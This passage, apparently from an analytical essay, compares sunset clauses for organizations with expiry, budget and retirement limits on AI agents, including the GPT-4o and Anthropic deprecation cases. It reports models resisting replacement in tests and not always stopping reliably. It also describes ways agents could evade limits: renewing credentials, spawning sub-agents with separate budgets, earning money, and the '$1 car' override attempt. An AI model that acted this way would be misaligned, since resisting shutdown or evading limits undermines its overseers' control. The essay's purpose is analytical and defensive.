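Automatic renewal weakens the limit further. Many login systems also issue a longer-lasting pass that software can use to get new short-lived ones without anyone's approval. The short expiry still helps if someone steals a short-lived pass, but an agent that holds the longer-lasting one can keep renewing its access until that pass expires.

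OpenAI replaced this version of its rules in October 2026. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), under the new version models should support people's attempts to correct them or shut them down, and should not delegate work to get around restrictions. Users can also override the principle that models should control side effects, which they previously could not do.

### Budgets of money and computing

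A fixed budget stops an agent when the money runs out. A payment card with a $4,000 limit would enforce the budget for the London trip even if the agent added up the prices incorrectly. Similarly, a company that rents out computers can stop a program once it has used a set amount of computing.

The budget also has to cover any other agents that do part of the work. OpenAI said in 2025 that an agent could start sub-agents only with authorization, and that those sub-agents had to stay within the same scope. Suppose the travel agent starts ten sub-agents and each of these starts ten more, making 111 agents. Together they can spend $4,000 if they share one budget, but $444,000 if each has its own $4,000 limit. Limiting each agent's spending doesn't limit the group's total, just as limiting the size of each Hutterite colony doesn't limit the total Hutterite population.

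An agent that earns money can outlast its budget. If it starts with B dollars, spends c a day and earns r a day, its money lasts:

B / (c − r) days

An agent with $4,000 and costs of $100 a day lasts 40 days if it earns nothing, 200 days if it earns $80 a day, and indefinitely if it earns $100 a day. A foundation can likewise last indefinitely if it spends no more than its investment returns.

The simplest remedy is to pay the earnings into an account that the agent can't use. Ordinary businesses also earn their own budgets, but their owners can withdraw the profits and close the business. The limit would be much weaker if the agent could open accounts or buy computing without its owner's knowledge. OpenAI's 2025 rules prohibited agents from acquiring resources without authorization, but a bank or cloud provider is better placed to enforce this than the agent.

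### One purpose for each deployment

A developer can limit a model to a single purpose in each product or job it is used for. In one of OpenAI's examples, an assistant in a recipe app declines to discuss sports news and offers help with cooking. In another, a customer tells a car dealer's sales assistant to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1, and the assistant refuses.

Both examples rely on the model to follow its instructions. The dealer could add an outside limit by having its payment system reject any sale below the listed price, which would stop the $1 sale even if the customer fooled the model. Okta, which sells access-control software, recommends giving an agent only the access its current task requires. An agent that summarizes one email, for instance, doesn't need access to the whole mailbox.

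As with special-purpose companies, the restriction limits what each deployment does but not the number of deployments. A single model can run in a recipe app, a car dealership and a bank at the same time.

### Who should decide on renewal

The user usually decides whether to extend an agent's permissions. A traveler who must pay for the extra time has some reason to refuse. A firm whose agent makes money all day has much less reason, even though the agent may harm other people. The company that supplies the model may also profit if it charges for use. Neither the user nor the supplier would lose much from renewal, unlike beneficiaries waiting for a trust to pay out.

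A government could hold the power instead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a government using it in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it disabled both models for all its customers the same day. It restored access to Fable 5 about two weeks later, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

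The order shows that an outsider can stop a widely used AI system within hours, whereas a Texas agency gets up to a year to finish its business. But an unjustified order takes effect just as quickly. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which the company believed involved a minor weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law. It had an interest in getting its models back, but its complaint about procedure is reasonable whether or not the models were safe. Anyone with the power to stop a system should have to explain why, so that others can correct mistakes.

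### How GPT-4o outlived its first end date

GPT-4o was the default model for most users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, points out that users got no transition period. Many complained on Reddit. One wrote that they relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role-play and "emotional nuance", and that GPT-5 felt different enough to affect their work.

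Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reversed the decision the next day. He said that paying users would get GPT-4o back and that OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. On 12 August he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later, and it kept to that date. It had reversed an earlier removal because, it said, some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. OpenAI said it had since made newer models more adjustable in tone and better at creative work, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

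Government agencies often survive for similar reasons. A small group that depends on an agency has a strong reason to defend it, while most other people barely notice whether it closes. GPT-4o's supporters had an easier task than an agency's supporters because they had to persuade only one company, not a legislature and a governor. A sunset date is especially weak when whoever set it can cancel it overnight and has paying customers who want it canceled.

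OpenAI was probably able to keep to the second date because most users had moved to newer models that offered much of what they wanted, just as a public body is easier to close when it has a successor. But OpenAI had helped reduce demand by letting only paying users choose GPT-4o in ChatGPT after August, so the 0.1% figure doesn't show how many people would have used it if it had stayed free. That share could still represent hundreds of thousands of people, since ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025.

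Strong demand for a model doesn't show that renewing it is a good idea. Willison quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. He also cites Casey Fiesler, a professor, who pointed out that people who relied on the model for advice could suffer if it disappeared without warning. Users' attachment could therefore be a reason both to retire the model and to do it slowly.

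This didn't require GPT-4o to want to survive, because its users did the campaigning. OpenAI also wasn't limiting itself by retiring the model, since it moved the users to its newer models. The retirement was also incomplete. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that GPT-4o would remain available through the API, which lets outside developers build the model into their own products.

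### Anthropic's commitments to retired models

Anthropic retires models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in proportion to their number. The company's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, lists four disadvantages of retiring them. Some models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, users lose models they value, and researchers lose the chance to study them. Most speculatively, retirement might harm the models themselves, if they have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

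To reduce these problems, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and Anthropic could use them to run the model again. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement and asked for more support for users who had become attached to particular models.

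Anthropic has since gone further for Claude Opus 3. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company formally retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot, and to developers on request. The model was popular with users and researchers. In its interview, it had also expressed interest in continuing to share its reflections, so Anthropic set up a newsletter for its essays. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models. Like GPT-4o's return, this renewal was for clients' benefit, but Anthropic planned it in advance rather than reversing a decision after a protest.

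Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. The notice that the two companies have given varies widely:

| Model | Where it was retired | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | ChatGPT | none |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | ChatGPT | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | ChatGPT | 30 days |
| OpenAI o3 | ChatGPT | 90 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's API | 62 days |
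| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic's API | 189 days |

For each active model, Anthropic also lists a date before which it doesn't expect to retire the model. Customers can expect the model to stay available until then, and unlike a program with a sunset clause, it continues afterward unless Anthropic acts. Claude Haiku 4.5's date was 15 October 2026, and the model was still active in early December. Once Anthropic announces a retirement date, the model stops on that date by default.

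Anthropic's promise to keep a model's weights resembles Atlantic's severance pay, since both are meant to make an ending easier to accept. Keeping the weights might make a model less likely to resist retirement. But it also makes the retirement less final, because Anthropic can bring the model back, whereas severance pay doesn't make a foundation easier to reopen.

In recent tests, most models accept being stopped when their instructions clearly require it, though not all do so reliably. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) reports that newer models are much less averse to being retired than older ones.

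Starlight isn't reassured by this trend and suspects that models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the companies that make them. This is hard to establish from what models say about themselves, because their answers depend on their training and on how people ask. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with its interviews.

### Where software differs from an organization

When an organization closes, its staff find other jobs and its knowledge scatters. Freedom to Marry's archive can help a new campaign, but nobody can restart the old one exactly as it was. But a company can restart a retired AI model from a file, as can anyone else who has the file. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, and OpenAI can't retire those copies or put an expiry date on them. The US government's order against Fable 5 worked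 within hours because customers reached the model through services that Anthropic could turn off.

Software can also work much faster than an organization, so its deadlines have to be shorter. Texas usually renews agencies for 12 years. An AI system doing the same kind of work 50 times as fast would finish 12 years' work in about 88 days.

An organization needs its employees to cooperate, so they can slow down a bad plan by refusing to take part, resigning or telling outsiders. A group of AI agents has no employees to do this. A model may refuse a request, but if all the agents are copies of one model, they may all make the same mistake. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, models were also not supposed to report wrongdoing on their own initiative. But AI agents have no salaries to protect, so they lack one of people's main reasons for keeping an organization open.

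### Why AI can be easier to limit

An AI system is much easier to pause than an organization. A company can stop an agent in the middle of a task, examine what it has done and restart it later. However, a sudden stop can leave work half finished, such as a trip with flights booked but no hotel. OpenAI told its models to plan for this by saving backups before irreversible steps and recording how to undo their actions. An expiry date works better if it leaves the agent enough time to finish safely or hand over the work.

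Software can also keep a complete record of an agent's actions, although the record may not show why the agent took them. Searing had to track down and interview people to learn whether four small nonprofits had really closed. A company can check its own records to see whether an agent stopped when its permission expired.

The greatest advantage is that a developer can run the same agent thousands of times, with and without an expiry date, and compare the results. The study of New Deal agencies included only 11 bodies with a sunset clause, and researchers can't observe how those same bodies would have fared without one.

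If an agent stops correctly in all n of its tests, its true failure rate p could still be above zero. The highest rate that would produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 successful tests, the developer can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. This would be excellent evidence by the standards of research on organizations. But if people then used the agent a million times, it could still fail to stop up to about 1,000 times.

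The calculation also assumes the tests resemble real use and the agent behaves the same way in both. OpenAI told its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even in an apparent simulation, partly so that tests would measure their ordinary behavior. Outsiders may also try things the testers didn't. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, several groups spent thousands of hours looking for ways around its safeguards against misuse. None found a method that worked broadly, but Anthropic still expected someone eventually would.
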